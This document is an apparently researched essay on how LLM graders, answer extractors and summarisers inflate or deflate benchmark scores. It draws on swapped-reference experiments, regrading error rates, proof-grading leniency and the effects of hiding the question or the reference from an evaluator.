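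The judge could still be too lenient. The prompt instructs it to accept equivalent phrasings and aliases, such as "USA" for "United States", and also an answer at "a different but correct level of specificity". A lenient judge could use that last clause to give credit for naming the country when the question asks for a city. Another instruction prohibits credit for a guess that lacks supporting reasoning and doesn't match any accepted answer. It doesn't cover a mismatched answer with persuasive reasoning, though the rest of the prompt implies that such an answer should fail.

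### Why the score can only go up

Suppose the rule has a loss rate of m₁ and a repair rate of r₁, counting accidental credit as repair. Of the responses that the rule marked wrong, the second reader also rejects a share m₂ of those with a right stated answer, and credits a share r₂ of those without one. A right answer is now lost only if both readers miss it, and a response earns undeserved credit if either reader grants it:

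m = m₁m₂

r = r₁ + (1 − r₁)r₂

The loss rate can only fall or stay the same, and the repair rate can only rise or stay the same. A change in either raises the score. Some of the increase is legitimate because it corrects the rule's failures. In the table's invented case, the rule misses 10% of right answers and wrongly credits 1% of the other responses. The second reader recovers 80% of the right answers the rule missed and wrongly credits 3% of the remaining responses it reads.

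| True share right | Score from the rule alone | Score after regrading |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18.8% | 22.8% |
| 50% | 45.5% | 51.0% |
| 80% | 72.2% | 79.2% |

Regrading is worthwhile for the two stronger candidates, whose scores move much closer to their true values. The weakest candidate's score goes from 1.2 points too low to 2.8 points too high. If the second reader credited 10% of the wrong responses instead of 3%, that candidate would score 28.3%.

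Adding more fallbacks makes this worse. With three second readers in sequence, each making independent errors at the 3% rate and reading only what the earlier ones rejected, the repair rate would reach about 9.6%. Designers tend to add fallbacks one at a time, when they notice a right answer being rejected. Nobody complains about a wrong answer that got credit, so the additions all tend to raise the score.

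One-way regrading is harmless when r₂ is close to zero. That is most plausible when the second reader only has to recognise a different way of writing a number or name, and must point to an answer that the response contains. Even when r₂ is higher, regrading may not undermine a particular conclusion, such as that training improved a model. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters scored 58.1% on HotpotQA before training and up to 74.3% afterwards. A lenient judge with the same error rates before and after training would make that improvement look smaller than it was.

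One-way regrading leaves the rule's false credits in place, because the second reader gets only the answers the rule marked wrong. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) describes an example from tests of models that reason in Greek, which uses a comma as the decimal mark and a full stop to separate thousands. The paper's grading rule removed commas, so it read "3,5" as 35, which could make a wrong answer match the reference. It also read "114.200" as 114.2, and it marked five right answers wrong for this reason among 1,100 mathematics responses. One-way regrading could have recovered all five, but it would not have corrected any false matches.

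The alternative is to let the second reader change marks in both directions. In the evaluation of chatbot interfaces, the letter from GPT-4o mini replaced the rule's result regardless of which was right. This takes more work, because the model has to read every response. It takes less work to re-read a random sample of the responses that the rule marked right and estimate how many should have been marked wrong.

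Publishing the scores from before and after regrading also helps. The rule's score is a lower bound on the candidate's true accuracy if the rule almost never credits a wrong answer, and the regraded score is an upper bound if the second reader almost never misses a right one. When the two scores are half a point apart, the choice between them hardly matters, but when they are ten points apart, someone should look at the responses whose grades changed.

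### What a summariser can change

The grader reads the summariser's text instead of the candidate's response. If the summary has a right answer where the response did not, the error occurs before grading starts, so tests of the grader alone won't detect it. The bias formula applies to summarisers as it does to graders. If a summariser adds a right answer to 5% of the responses that lack one and never loses a right answer, a candidate with a true accuracy of 20% would score 24%, even with a perfect grader.

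The simplest way for a summary to improve a response is to leave something out. *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) quotes a response to a question about which animals would decline if gulls disappeared. The model first gave the correct answer, krill, then changed it to herring, although it said in its explanation that the number of herring would increase. A summariser that aims for a coherent account might keep the explanation and the first answer and drop the final one. Every sentence in the summary would be based on the response, but the answer would have changed from wrong to right.

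A summariser can also remove doubt. Suppose a response to the runner question ends, "This gives 5 m/s, or possibly 20 m/s if the question means something else." The response doesn't commit to either value, but a summary that reads "The runner's average speed is 5 m/s" presents one of them as its answer. If the response had offered only 5 m/s but sounded unsure, most readers would give it credit anyway, so the summary would not change the mark.

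A summary that omits a response's doubt can still distort other measurements. If a summariser dropped the line "Confidence: 40%", the grader of Humanity's Last Exam would record its default confidence of 100. The accuracy score would not change, but the candidate would look badly overconfident.

The risk that a summariser will complete a missing step is particularly high when the response was cut off. Readers expect a summary to have a conclusion, so the model may add one that the response never reached. It could finish the incomplete response to the runner question with a single division. Instructing it to "state the final answer" would make this more likely, because the instruction implies that there is one.

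Finally, the summariser may correct an error. If the candidate wrote "100 / 20 = 4 m/s", the summariser may write 5 without comment. Language models generate text that is likely given what came before, and for a capable model the right result of an easy calculation is much more likely than the wrong one. To reproduce the mistake, it has to copy a number it would not otherwise predict. A stronger model may be better at following an instruction to copy faithfully, but it will also detect more errors, and it is hard to predict which effect is larger.

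Summaries can also lower scores. The summariser may omit one of the required parts of a long answer, or replace an unusual but correct term with a common one that means something slightly different. Weak summarisers probably make more of these errors, which is one reason designers prefer strong ones.

### How often the right answer is there to be found

A failed response often contains material that a summariser could use to rescue it. Caldarella and colleagues studied how often reasoning models reach a right answer and then abandon it. They cut off each reasoning trace (the working that a model writes before its answer) after each line in turn, then added a sentence saying that the model had suddenly found the answer, which forced it to give one immediately. If any of these early answers was right and the final one was wrong, they counted the extra reasoning as harmful.

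On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen3 answered 55.8% correctly. On a further 22.1%, half of its failures, it could give the right answer at some earlier point but ended with a wrong one. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers, this happened in 33.3% of all attempts, or about 80% of the failures. The rates for Intern-S1, another open-weight model, were similar, at 20.3% on GPQA and 33.3% on the AIME.

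If a summariser picked out the right early answer whenever there was one, Qwen3's score on GPQA would rise from 55.8% to 77.9%. A real summariser would fall short of this, because it wouldn't always know which of several intermediate answers was right and would sometimes replace a right final answer with a wrong earlier one. A stronger summariser would choose better, because it could check the answers against its own solution.

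The forced answers also overstate what the original trace contains, because the model produced them in response to the added sentence and the right answer may never appear in the trace. Some were probably lucky guesses. GPQA is multiple-choice, and Qwen3's traces there averaged about 126 lines, which gave it many chances to be right once. With no reasoning, it answered 37% of the questions correctly. Guessing is a less convincing explanation for the AIME, where the answer can be any of a large set of numbers. In the paper's tests with images, the harmful pattern was also more common for free-form questions than for multiple-choice ones, which is the opposite of what guessing would produce.

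A summariser that reads the candidate's full reasoning trace may find the right answer in a large share of failed attempts, along with plausible arguments for it. The final message alone contains few discarded answers for the summariser to revive.

### Evidence on how faithfully models rewrite

Anugraha, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *R3*, had people rate model-written summaries of reasoning. They were building training data for reward models, which score other models' responses, and about a fifth of their DeepSeek-R1 reasoning traces were too long or repetitive. They used GPT-4.1 mini to shorten the trace in any example over 4,096 tokens, with instructions to remove redundant "thinking loops" and keep the same tone, style and progression of thought.

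Five of the researchers rated 84 summaries for faithfulness on a scale from 1 to 3. The average was 2.8, which they take as confirming the data's quality. That conclusion is reasonable for training data, but a benchmark needs a stricter standard.

First, the middle rating allows minor omissions and "slightly altered emphasis" as long as the general logic and outcome are preserved, so a summary that makes a hesitant answer sound firm could receive it. Second, the average hides some serious failures. One rater's 20 marks averaged 2.6, with a reported spread of 0.8. If that spread is a standard deviation, three or four of the 20 summaries must have received the lowest mark, which is for omitting key reasoning or introducing incorrect logic. Another rater gave all seven of their summaries the top mark, so the raters may have differed in strictness or been given different examples.

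The ratings don't distinguish omissions from additions or show how many summaries changed a wrong answer to a right one. DeepSeek-R1 was also a strong reasoning model, probably at least as capable as GPT-4.1 mini on these tasks. The reverse arrangement, in which a strong model summarises a weak one's answers, is more worrying.

Similar wording would be natural in an evaluation prompt. But if a summariser is told to remove "thinking loops", it will cut passages where the candidate moves back and forth between two answers, and these may be the only sign that the candidate never settled on one.

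Kirouane and Petrocheilos had a related problem when they needed Greek reasoning traces for training. A translator asked to put an existing chain of thought into Greek returned a tidy summary, without the false starts and corrections they wanted. They instead had a language model solve each question again in Greek, and kept the trace only if it reached the known answer. They don't report how often the translator summarised, but their observation suggests that a model may clean up reasoning even when asked only to translate it.

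Mishra and colleagues provide a more exact measurement. They started with symbolic mathematics problems, whose answers a program could compute, and had GPT-4 rewrite each one as a story. When they checked 245 of the stories by hand, 30 (12.2%) no longer had the same answer as the original. These were school-level problems, and GPT-4 had examples of faithful rewriting in its prompt.

They had GPT-4 translate each story back into symbols without seeing the original, and discarded the problem if the two answers differed. This removed 25 of the 30 unfaithful stories but also discarded seven good ones. An evaluation could check summaries in a similar way, by extracting one answer from the original response and another from the summary and having a person read the cases where they differ. The check would miss a case if the extractor made the same repair as the summariser, so it is better to extract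 the original response's answer with a text-matching rule wherever the format allows it.

The 12.2% is a rate of changed answers in general. There is no reason to expect a model's mistakes in rewriting a problem to make it easier, but when a capable model rewrites a wrong response, its changes are more likely to move the answer towards the right one, because that is the answer the model would have given.

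### Agents and rewritten final answers

The same questions arise with agents, which are language models that use tools over many steps. An agent researching a question on the web may collect far more text than it can process at once, so its developers may have a second model condense each page. Another model may turn the agent's notes into a short final answer.

The model that writes the final answer is in the same position as a summariser. If the notes contain two conflicting dates and it selects the right one, it made that decision itself. The page summariser works before the candidate has responded, so it doesn't repair a response as a grader or extractor can, but it can still cause the wrong model to get the credit. A strong model that summarises a page with the research question in view may write down the answer from memory, even if the page doesn't contain it, and the agent then only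 has to copy it.

Whether it is an error to count the helper models' contribution depends on what the score is meant to describe. If a company sells the whole system, the helper models are part of the product and their contribution belongs in the result. A leaderboard that lists only the main agent's name credits the whole result to one model. It can't fairly compare two agents that use different page summarisers, even if both answered the same questions under the same grader.

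Researchers can separate the helper's contribution from the agent's by keeping the agent fixed and changing only the helper. This takes little work when the helper rewrites the final answer, because they can save the agent's notes once and give them to several rewriters. If stronger rewriters score higher, they may be losing fewer of the agent's correct answers or repairing more of its wrong ones, so someone still has to read the cases where the rewriters disagree. Testing a page summariser takes more work, because its output changes what the agent does next and each version needs a fresh run. Researchers can also remove the answer from a page before the summariser reads it. If the answer still appears in the summary, the summariser supplied it.

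Some tasks don't need a rewriter. In their programming tasks, Zhang and colleagues graded the last program that the agent itself had run, and gave credit only if it passed every test they had kept. No other model could improve the program before it was scored. For written answers, the closest equivalent is to have the candidate state its final answer in a short form, so that no other model has to write it.

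## When the grader relies on its own knowledge

Suppose a response to the runner question gives the speed as 18 kilometres per hour. That equals 5 metres per second, so the response is right, but a grader has to be able to convert the units to check it. A model that can do this can also divide 100 by 20, so it can work out the answer without the response.

A grader needs knowledge of the subject to recognise a right answer in unexpected wording. But a model with that knowledge will often have its own answer to the question, and it may compare the response with that answer instead of the reference. If so, a more capable grader will mark fewer right answers wrong but will be more likely to replace the benchmark's standard with its own. How serious the problem is depends largely on what the grader receives along with the response.

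### Knowing an answer and recognising it

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a grader's accuracy depends on whether it can answer the question. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older benchmark of conversations. Six models answered all 200 questions, and human experts marked the responses. Five of the models then graded the same responses. Because these graders had answered the questions themselves, the researchers knew which ones each could answer.

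The table shows how well three of the graders agreed with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Each grader worked with no reference, an answer it had written itself, or a reference that a person had written or corrected.

| Grader | Its own answer to the question | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
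| GPT-4o | right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | right | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | wrong | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | right | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | wrong | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, the graders did little better than chance on questions they had answered wrongly. The gap between these questions and the ones they had answered correctly closes when the grader has a human reference, so although questions that are hard to answer may also be hard to grade, this can't explain most of the gap. Qwen 2.5 7B with a human reference agreed with the experts more closely than GPT-4o did without one.

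A grader therefore doesn't have to be able to solve a question if it is given the answer, which makes the dilemma much less serious. Matching two answers takes some knowledge, such as of units and synonyms, but much less than answering the question.

Matching still goes wrong, usually through losses, where the grader rejects a correct answer. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of questions about statutes, compared an LLM grader's verdicts on GPT-4o's answers with those of two human raters. Of all the answers, the grader rejected 10.8% that the raters had accepted and accepted 0.9% that the raters had rejected, so the score came out 9.9 points too low. The raters accepted 72% of the answers, which makes the loss rate m 15.0% and the repair rate r 3.2%. Many of the losses may be answers that are consistent with the facts but less specific than the official one. How specific an answer must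 be is partly a matter of convention, so a more knowledgeable grader might not do better.

### References that contradict the grader

When the reference answer matches what the grader already knows, nobody can tell which of the two the grader used. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) separated them by replacing correct reference answers with wrong ones. Its roughly 3,450 questions came from four datasets: NQ-Open and PopQA (general knowledge), SciQ (science) and FreshQA (which includes facts that change over time).

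In a random swap, the new reference came from another question with the same type of answer, so that a person replaced a person and a number replaced a number. For a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, Bing Russell replaced Shere Khan. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a wrong but believable alternative, such as "glaciers" for "volcanoes" in a question about what Iceland is made of. GPT-4o then wrote one response giving the original answer and one giving the swapped answer. This produced four pairings for each question:

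- The original reference with the original answer, which the grader should mark correct.
- The original reference with the swapped answer, which it should mark incorrect.
- The swapped reference with the swapped answer, which it should mark correct.
- The swapped reference with the original answer, which it should mark incorrect.

The correct verdict depends only on whether the response matches the reference, so the grader can match "Bing Russell" to "Bing Russell" without any knowledge of the subject. The researchers tested three GPT models, three Llama models and seven Qwen models with OpenAI's widely used grading prompt from the SimpleQA benchmark. Two of the Qwen models were "thinking" versions, which reason at length before they answer.

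The effect was largest for random swaps on SciQ. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts for six of the graders. It also shows separate figures for the two pairings that used a swapped reference.

| Grader | Original reference | Swapped reference | Swapped reference, swapped answer | Swapped reference, original answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 14.0 | 85.5 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 14.7 | 83.9 |
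| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7 | 35.1 | 47.1 | 23.1 |
| Qwen-3-4B, thinking | 98.3 | 58.3 | 92.7 | 24.0 |
| Qwen-3-30B, thinking | 99.0 | 85.2 | 94.4 | 74.6 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 98.8 | 91.8 |

GPT-4o's accuracy fell by almost half, mainly because it rejected 86% of the responses that matched the swapped reference. Qwen-3-30B behaved almost the same way. In the bias formula, this is a very high loss rate, so the error lowers scores.

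The thinking models made the opposite error. The smaller one accepted nearly every response that matched the swapped reference, as it should have, but also 76% of those that gave the original answer. It seems to have credited responses that agreed with either the reference or its own knowledge. Half of the responses in this test deserve credit, so a perfect grader would report 50%. GPT-4o would report about 14%, the small thinking model about 84%, and GPT-5 about 54%.

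A grader's own knowledge can therefore raise or lower a score. A response that matches the reference loses credit when the grader's own answer is different, and one that contradicts the reference gets undeserved credit when it matches the grader's answer.

### Size, reasoning and instructions

Lee, Hwang and colleagues conclude that the problem persists in more capable graders. Their results support this for larger models that don't reason at length. With random reference swaps in SciQ, accuracy fell from 57.2% for Qwen-2.5-7B to 45.7% for the 32B model and 35.1% for the 72B model. A larger model has more knowledge that can conflict with the reference, and the extra parameters apparently did not make it follow the reference more closely.

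The results for reasoning models don't fit the conclusion. Qwen-3-30B lost 49.3 points under the swapped references, while its thinking version lost 13.8. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets with either type of swap. Size also helped, since the 30B thinking model did much better than the 4B one. A knowledgeable grader can evidently follow a reference that it has reason to reject, so the dilemma can be avoided. But benchmark designers often choose small, cheap models as graders, and the 4B thinking model's results show that reasoning alone doesn't make such a model safe to use.

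The researchers also tried to correct GPT-4o by changing the prompt. The table shows how many points its accuracy on SciQ fell when they swapped the reference.

| Prompt | Random swap | Plausible swap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Instruction to rely only on the reference | 34.1 | 20.2 |
| Worked examples with swapped references | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 66.2 | 17.8 |
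| Reasoning, with a majority vote over several attempts | 65.4 | 11.8 |

A direct instruction reduced the problem on every dataset but left most of it in place. Humanity's Last Exam gives its grader, o3-mini, a similar instruction. As a reasoning model, o3-mini may follow it more often than GPT-4o did, but it was not among the thirteen graders tested.

Asking the grader for written reasoning reduced the harm from plausible swaps on all four datasets but increased the harm from random swaps on all except PopQA. The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them GPT-4o had used its own knowledge to override the reference. For the question about Mowgli, it wrote that the reference and the response both gave the incorrect name and that the answer should be Shere Khan, then marked the response wrong. These cases were selected because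 they were failures, so they show how the error happens but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

### How often this happens with real references

Swapping in random reference answers probably exaggerates the problem. It can produce references that a real benchmark would not contain, such as one naming Bing Russell as Mowgli's enemy, and a grader might reasonably infer that something has gone wrong with the prompt. Plausible swaps are closer to the mistakes in real benchmarks, and graders followed those references more often. On SciQ, GPT-4o accepted 60.5% of the responses that matched a plausible but wrong reference, compared with 14.0% after random swaps. GPT-5 accepted 99.8% after plausible swaps.

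Graders often disagree with genuine references. When Lee, Hwang and colleagues asked GPT-4o the questions directly, its answer differed from the reference on 96 of 1,000 SciQ questions, 327 of 1,000 from NQ-Open and 200 of 452 from FreshQA. They then tested graders on such questions, using the grader's own answer as the swapped reference. On NQ-Open, the graders were about equally accurate with the genuine reference and the swapped one.

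The researchers take this as evidence that graders work reliably when the reference agrees with what they know. The result also suggests that ordinary disagreement does little harm. The original reference contradicted the grader's answer on all of these questions, so a grader that relied on its own answer should have done clearly worse with that reference. Perhaps a grader that gets a question wrong is usually unsure of its answer and accepts the right one when it sees it. Some disagreements may also be small, such as "secularism" where the reference has "separationism".

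The other results fit this explanation. Graders overrode the swapped reference more often when it named a famous person than when it named an obscure one, and less often for facts that change quickly, where a model's knowledge is less settled. A grader seems most likely to ignore a reference when it has high confidence in its own answer and the reference looks absurd.

Krumdick and colleagues found that graders usually followed a subtly wrong reference and rejected right answers, although they occasionally noticed the mistake and overruled it. The researchers made these references by changing the final answer in human-written ones while keeping the style the same. On the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, the average agreement between the graders and the experts was 0.69 with the correct references, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with the edited ones. An unrelated reference from another question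 did far less harm, with agreement of 0.50.

When the grader overrules a mistaken reference, its verdict on that response is fairer, but the benchmark becomes less consistent because a candidate's score depends on which mistakes the grader detects. Correcting the references before grading starts is better, and there may be many to correct. Krumdick and colleagues reviewed the 40 MT-Bench references, which GPT-4 had written, and found that 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning. People don't have to write every replacement. References that GPT-4o wrote and people then checked gave agreement of 0.61, not far below the 0.69 for human-written ones.

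### The case for giving the grader more

In *Graders should cheat*, Zhou, Arnold and colleagues (2025) argue that a grader should receive any information that makes its task easier, as long as the candidate doesn't see it. This "privileged information" can be a worked solution, guidelines for grading a specific question, earlier human ratings, search results or a description of an image. They argue that with this help, a weak model can grade a stronger one.

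In their experiments, a grader saw two responses and chose the better one or declared a tie. The most relevant test used Olympiad-level problems from MathOdyssey, of which GPT-4 Turbo had solved only about 10%. Human experts compared 136 pairs of solutions, and the researchers measured how closely the graders' preferences matched the experts', using a rank correlation where 1 is perfect. Giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked solutions raised its correlation by 0.37, to 0.71. Even the small graders Gemma 2 27B and Gemini 1.5 Flash did better with the solutions than any grader did without them.

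A simple program checked only whether each final answer was mathematically equal to the reference and preferred the response that passed. Its correlation was 0.60, and only three of the language-model graders beat it. When final answers are formulas or numbers, such a program may therefore remove much of the need for a knowledgeable grader.

Two other benchmarks gave similar results. On RewardBench, where a grader has to pick the response that people preferred, guidelines raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy from 88.1% to 94.4% and Gemini 1.5 Flash's from 82.1% to 88.0%. On Vibe-Eval, a set of 269 questions about images, privileged information more than doubled the correlation between the graders' scores and the average human rating. Both Gemini models then predicted that average better than an individual human did. Most of this gain came from the reference answer.

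Some of these gains are probably overstated. For two parts of RewardBench, the researchers had a model derive the guidelines from 20 rated responses in each subset, then used them to grade the whole subset. They also describe basing the Vibe-Eval guidelines on people's ratings of the same prompts. A guideline that summarises the human ratings will help a grader predict them. The mathematics test doesn't have this weakness, because its extra information was a solution written in advance.

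Privileged information did not reduce Gemini 1.5 Pro's preference for its own responses. On Vibe-Eval, that preference could account for 43.3% of its grading errors without the information and 45.5% with it. The share of errors that a preference for long responses could explain fell from 73.3% to 63.6%.

These findings are compatible with the swapped-reference tests. Zhou and colleagues gave graders correct information, which usually agrees with a capable grader's own knowledge and fills gaps in it, whereas Lee, Hwang and colleagues gave them false information. A designer who has checked the references can expect results closer to those of Zhou and colleagues.

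A reference can also mislead a grader when a question has many good answers. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had graders look for errors in news summaries. When the graders could see the original article, a larger share of the errors they reported were real. Adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that improvement. The graders may have treated harmless differences between the two summaries as mistakes. A reference did help on questions with a single right answer.

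### Grading without a reference

When no reference answer exists, or the designers skip writing one to save effort, the grader has to rely on its own knowledge or on how plausible the response looks.

In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) tested this with 755 questions about perovskite solar cells. Many required statistics that no model is likely to know, such as the median efficiency of a group of devices. The researchers could compute every answer from a database of 45,441 device records. Six question-answering systems used Qwen3-14B to write 4,530 responses, of which 20.4% were correct.

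Three graders marked every response under three conditions: with the reference answer, with the passages and database results the system had retrieved, and with only the question and the response.

| Grader | Extra information | Wrong answers accepted (r) | Right answers rejected (m) | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | reference | 0.1% | 2.3% | 20.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | retrieved material | 8.9% | 33.2% | 20.8% |
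| Claude Opus 5.5 | none | 11.1% | 30.7% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | reference | 10.3% | 16.6% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | retrieved material | 30.1% | 40.9% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | none | 45.7% | 41.1% | 48.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | reference | 17.0% | 7.3% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | retrieved material | 25.6% | 44.5% | 31.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | none | 58.0% | 22.4% | 62.1% |

When given the reference answer, Claude Opus 5.5 made almost no grading errors, while the smaller models still inflated the score. Choosing a weak grader to prevent it from solving the questions itself would have made the inflation worse here.

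Without the reference, even Opus rejected almost a third of the correct answers. The retrieved material barely helped, because a grader can't confirm a median over hundreds of devices from eight passages. The score of 20.8% is very close to the true figure only because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out, which is the crossover the bias formula predicts.

The graders' errors also varied between systems. One system could query the database directly and had a true accuracy of 52.6%. With only the question and the response, Opus accepted 46.6% of this system's wrong answers and put its accuracy at 66.4%. Precise figures from a database query probably look credible even when the query was wrong. Another system had no access to the literature and answered from memory. Its true accuracy was 4.2%, but both Qwen graders ranked it first when they had no extra information, accepting 67.9% and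 91.3% of its wrong answers.

Shared knowledge may be part of the reason. Qwen3-14B had written these answers, so it was grading them with the same knowledge it had used to produce them. Krumdick and colleagues likewise found that graders wrongly accepted their own responses more often than other models', especially when they had no reference answer or had written the reference themselves. But the smaller Qwen3-8B was even more lenient towards the answers from memory, and it could simply be accepting anything fluent.

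A better grader can't reliably make up for missing information. In another test, Kumar and colleagues had three graders, whose prices differed by a factor of 10 or more, check claims with and without the source text. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of errors caught and the share of sound claims left alone. Chance is 0.5. The best score without the source was 0.587, and the worst score with it was 0.775. Unlike in the solar cell case, the source contained the information needed to settle the question.

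### Proofs that earn too many marks

A mathematical proof can't be graded by its final answer, because the question often states the conclusion. The grader has to decide whether each step follows, and a capable grader may see how to justify a step that the candidate left unjustified. Giving full marks for that step is a form of repair, because the grader supplied the missing argument. Graders usually give partial marks for proofs, so repair inflates the mark rather than producing a wrong verdict.

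In *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of university-level proofs, some proofs about graphs (networks of points and lines) depended on the graph being connected but did not state this assumption. A human expert gave them 0.5 out of 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 praised the structure of one flawed proof and gave it 0.9 without mentioning the omission, while GPT-5.2 Pro identified the flaw. The model graders also sometimes found a fatal error and still gave generous marks. A stricter marking scheme might correct this leniency, but better mathematical knowledge would not.

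Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, tested LLM graders on 48 flawed solutions to problems from the 2025 United States Mathematical Olympiad. They took correct proofs and inserted errors chosen to lose a particular number of marks out of 7. Two experts then graded the flawed proofs. The LLM graders saw either the problem and proof alone, or those plus the reference solution and marking scheme.

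The experts' agreement with each other was 0.76 on a version of kappa that penalises large differences more heavily. No grader reached 0.70 with the full information, and the best without it reached 0.53. The average errors were mostly in the candidate's favour. Even with the reference solution, the marking scheme and a majority vote over 16 attempts, Kimi K2.5 gave 2.15 marks too many on average, Qwen3.5-27B 1.81 and Gemini 3 Pro 1.38. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 0.62 too few.

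The design may have encouraged generous marking. Each flawed proof was an edited version of a correct one, so a grader that looked for similarities to the reference solution would have found many. Similarity also misled an earlier grader, based on OpenAI's o3. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports that it sometimes gave high marks to solutions that followed the structure of the marking scheme although their central claim was false. Overall, however, its errors were roughly balanced. It gave more than one mark too many in 10.8% of cases and more than one mark too few in 12.2%. It made the most errors on solutions that o3 had written.

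The reference solution and marking scheme did not help every grader of proofs. GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-8B agreed with the experts better without them. On inspection, Ospanov and colleagues found that small models often failed to follow the reference solution and invented claims about it. Withholding this information can also change the direction of the error. On a separate set of model-written flawed proofs, Qwen3.5-27B with its reasoning switched off was too generous by 1.54 marks with the full information and too strict by 3.40 marks without it.

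Grading without reference material works poorly for strong models too. *RefGrader* (2025) found that graders given only a problem and its proof, and told to find every error before choosing a mark, struggled to predict the human marks.

Ospanov and colleagues reduced the generosity with a grading procedure called MABGrader, in which a model writes a justification for every mark from 0 to 7. The same model then rates how fair the justifications are over 16 rounds, returning most often to those it has rated highly or examined least. This makes the model assess the case for a low mark even when the proof looks convincing. Kimi K2.5's average excess fell from 2.15 marks to 0.20, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 1.38 to 0.34, but Qwen3.5-27B went from too generous to 0.98 marks too strict.

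Agreement with the experts rose for all four graders, but it reached only 0.35 for Kimi K2.5. That model's average mark was nearly right, even though many of its individual marks were not. The method also needs a correct reference solution and a marking scheme. Olympiad organisers routinely produce both, but new mathematics rarely has either.

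## Hiding the question, the options or the reference answer

An evaluator model can't solve a question that it can't reconstruct. If it receives only "5 m/s", it can't infer that the question was about a runner, so it can't check or correct the speed. Designers can therefore prevent some corrections to the weaker model's answers by limiting the evaluator's input, without relying on it to follow an instruction.

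Even if the designers withhold the question, the evaluator may be able to infer it from the response and the other information it needs for its task. Suppose a response notes that the runner covered 100 metres in 20 seconds, then breaks off before giving an answer. An evaluator that is also shown "B) 5 m/s" can work out that the question asked for the runner's speed and record B.

### How much an evaluator gains from seeing the question

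Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, measured this gain in a study of how to save money by stopping a model's reasoning early and having a cheaper model, Jev, choose the answer. Jev scores a fixed set of options in a single pass and writes no text. It received the question, the options and roughly the last 1,000 tokens of reasoning from one of seven other models. An extractor that receives the question and an unfinished response is in the same position, except that the researchers wanted Jev to find the right answer.

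With no reasoning to read, Jev answered 78.3% of the questions correctly in GPQA-Diamond, a subset of 198 especially hard GPQA questions. The researchers also tested 6,500 responses from five benchmarks, each stopped at 1,500 tokens. The original models were right 57.0% of the time when they had to answer at once from the last part of their own reasoning, while Jev was right 65.0% of the time with the same text. An evaluation that used Jev to extract answers would therefore score the original models eight percentage points higher on these responses than their own answers would.

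By contrast, when the reasoning was complete, Jev chose the same option as the original model 99.1% of the time, and its average accuracy was only 0.4 points higher. Seeing the question therefore seems to do little harm when a response reaches a clear answer, at least with this evaluator. Most of the risk comes from responses that stop early or never settle on an answer.

The risk also depends on whether the evaluator can reason in writing. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave weaker models the question and a growing share of a stronger model's reasoning, and recorded when each weaker model first got the answer right. They counted only cases where the stronger model was right and the weaker one succeeded at some point. On AIME problems, when a weaker model had to answer immediately, 94.5% of its first successes came after the reasoning had stated the answer.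 When it could continue the reasoning before answering, 88.1% came before that point.

On MMLU-Pro, where knowledge matters more than long calculation, 64.4% of first successes came before the reasoning had stated the answer, even though the weaker model had to reply immediately. A tight limit on the evaluator's output, such as GPT-4o mini's four-token limit in the chatbot evaluation, should therefore prevent many repairs in mathematics but fewer on questions of fact.

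### What hiding each input prevents, and what it costs

Hiding the question has the largest effect, because the evaluator then has to infer the task before it can solve it. But without the question, an extractor can't interpret responses such as "the second one", and a grader may be unable to judge whether "1945" is precise enough to match "September 1945".

If an extractor can't see the options, it can't choose one by elimination. But it also can't convert "5 m/s" to the letter B, so another step has to match the answer to an option. A designer can instead hide the options from the candidate, which then has to produce its own answer. This changes the test, because many multiple-choice questions depend on their options. For *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025), two people checked whether each question was specific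 enough to answer without options and had only one right answer. Only 126 of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions passed. In a sample of 800 MMLU-Pro questions, from which a model had already removed the most obviously unsuitable ones, 493 passed. The remaining MMLU-Pro questions included far fewer from law, psychology and history.

Hiding the reference answer stops an extractor from reading an ambiguous response as if it agreed with the reference. Hiding it from a grader usually does more harm than good, as the tests on solar cell questions showed. Chandak and colleagues found that when leading models graded GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro responses without a reference, more than 80% of the models' errors gave undeserved credit. However, graders that rely on the reference alone give low scores to correct answers that it omits, as *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out.

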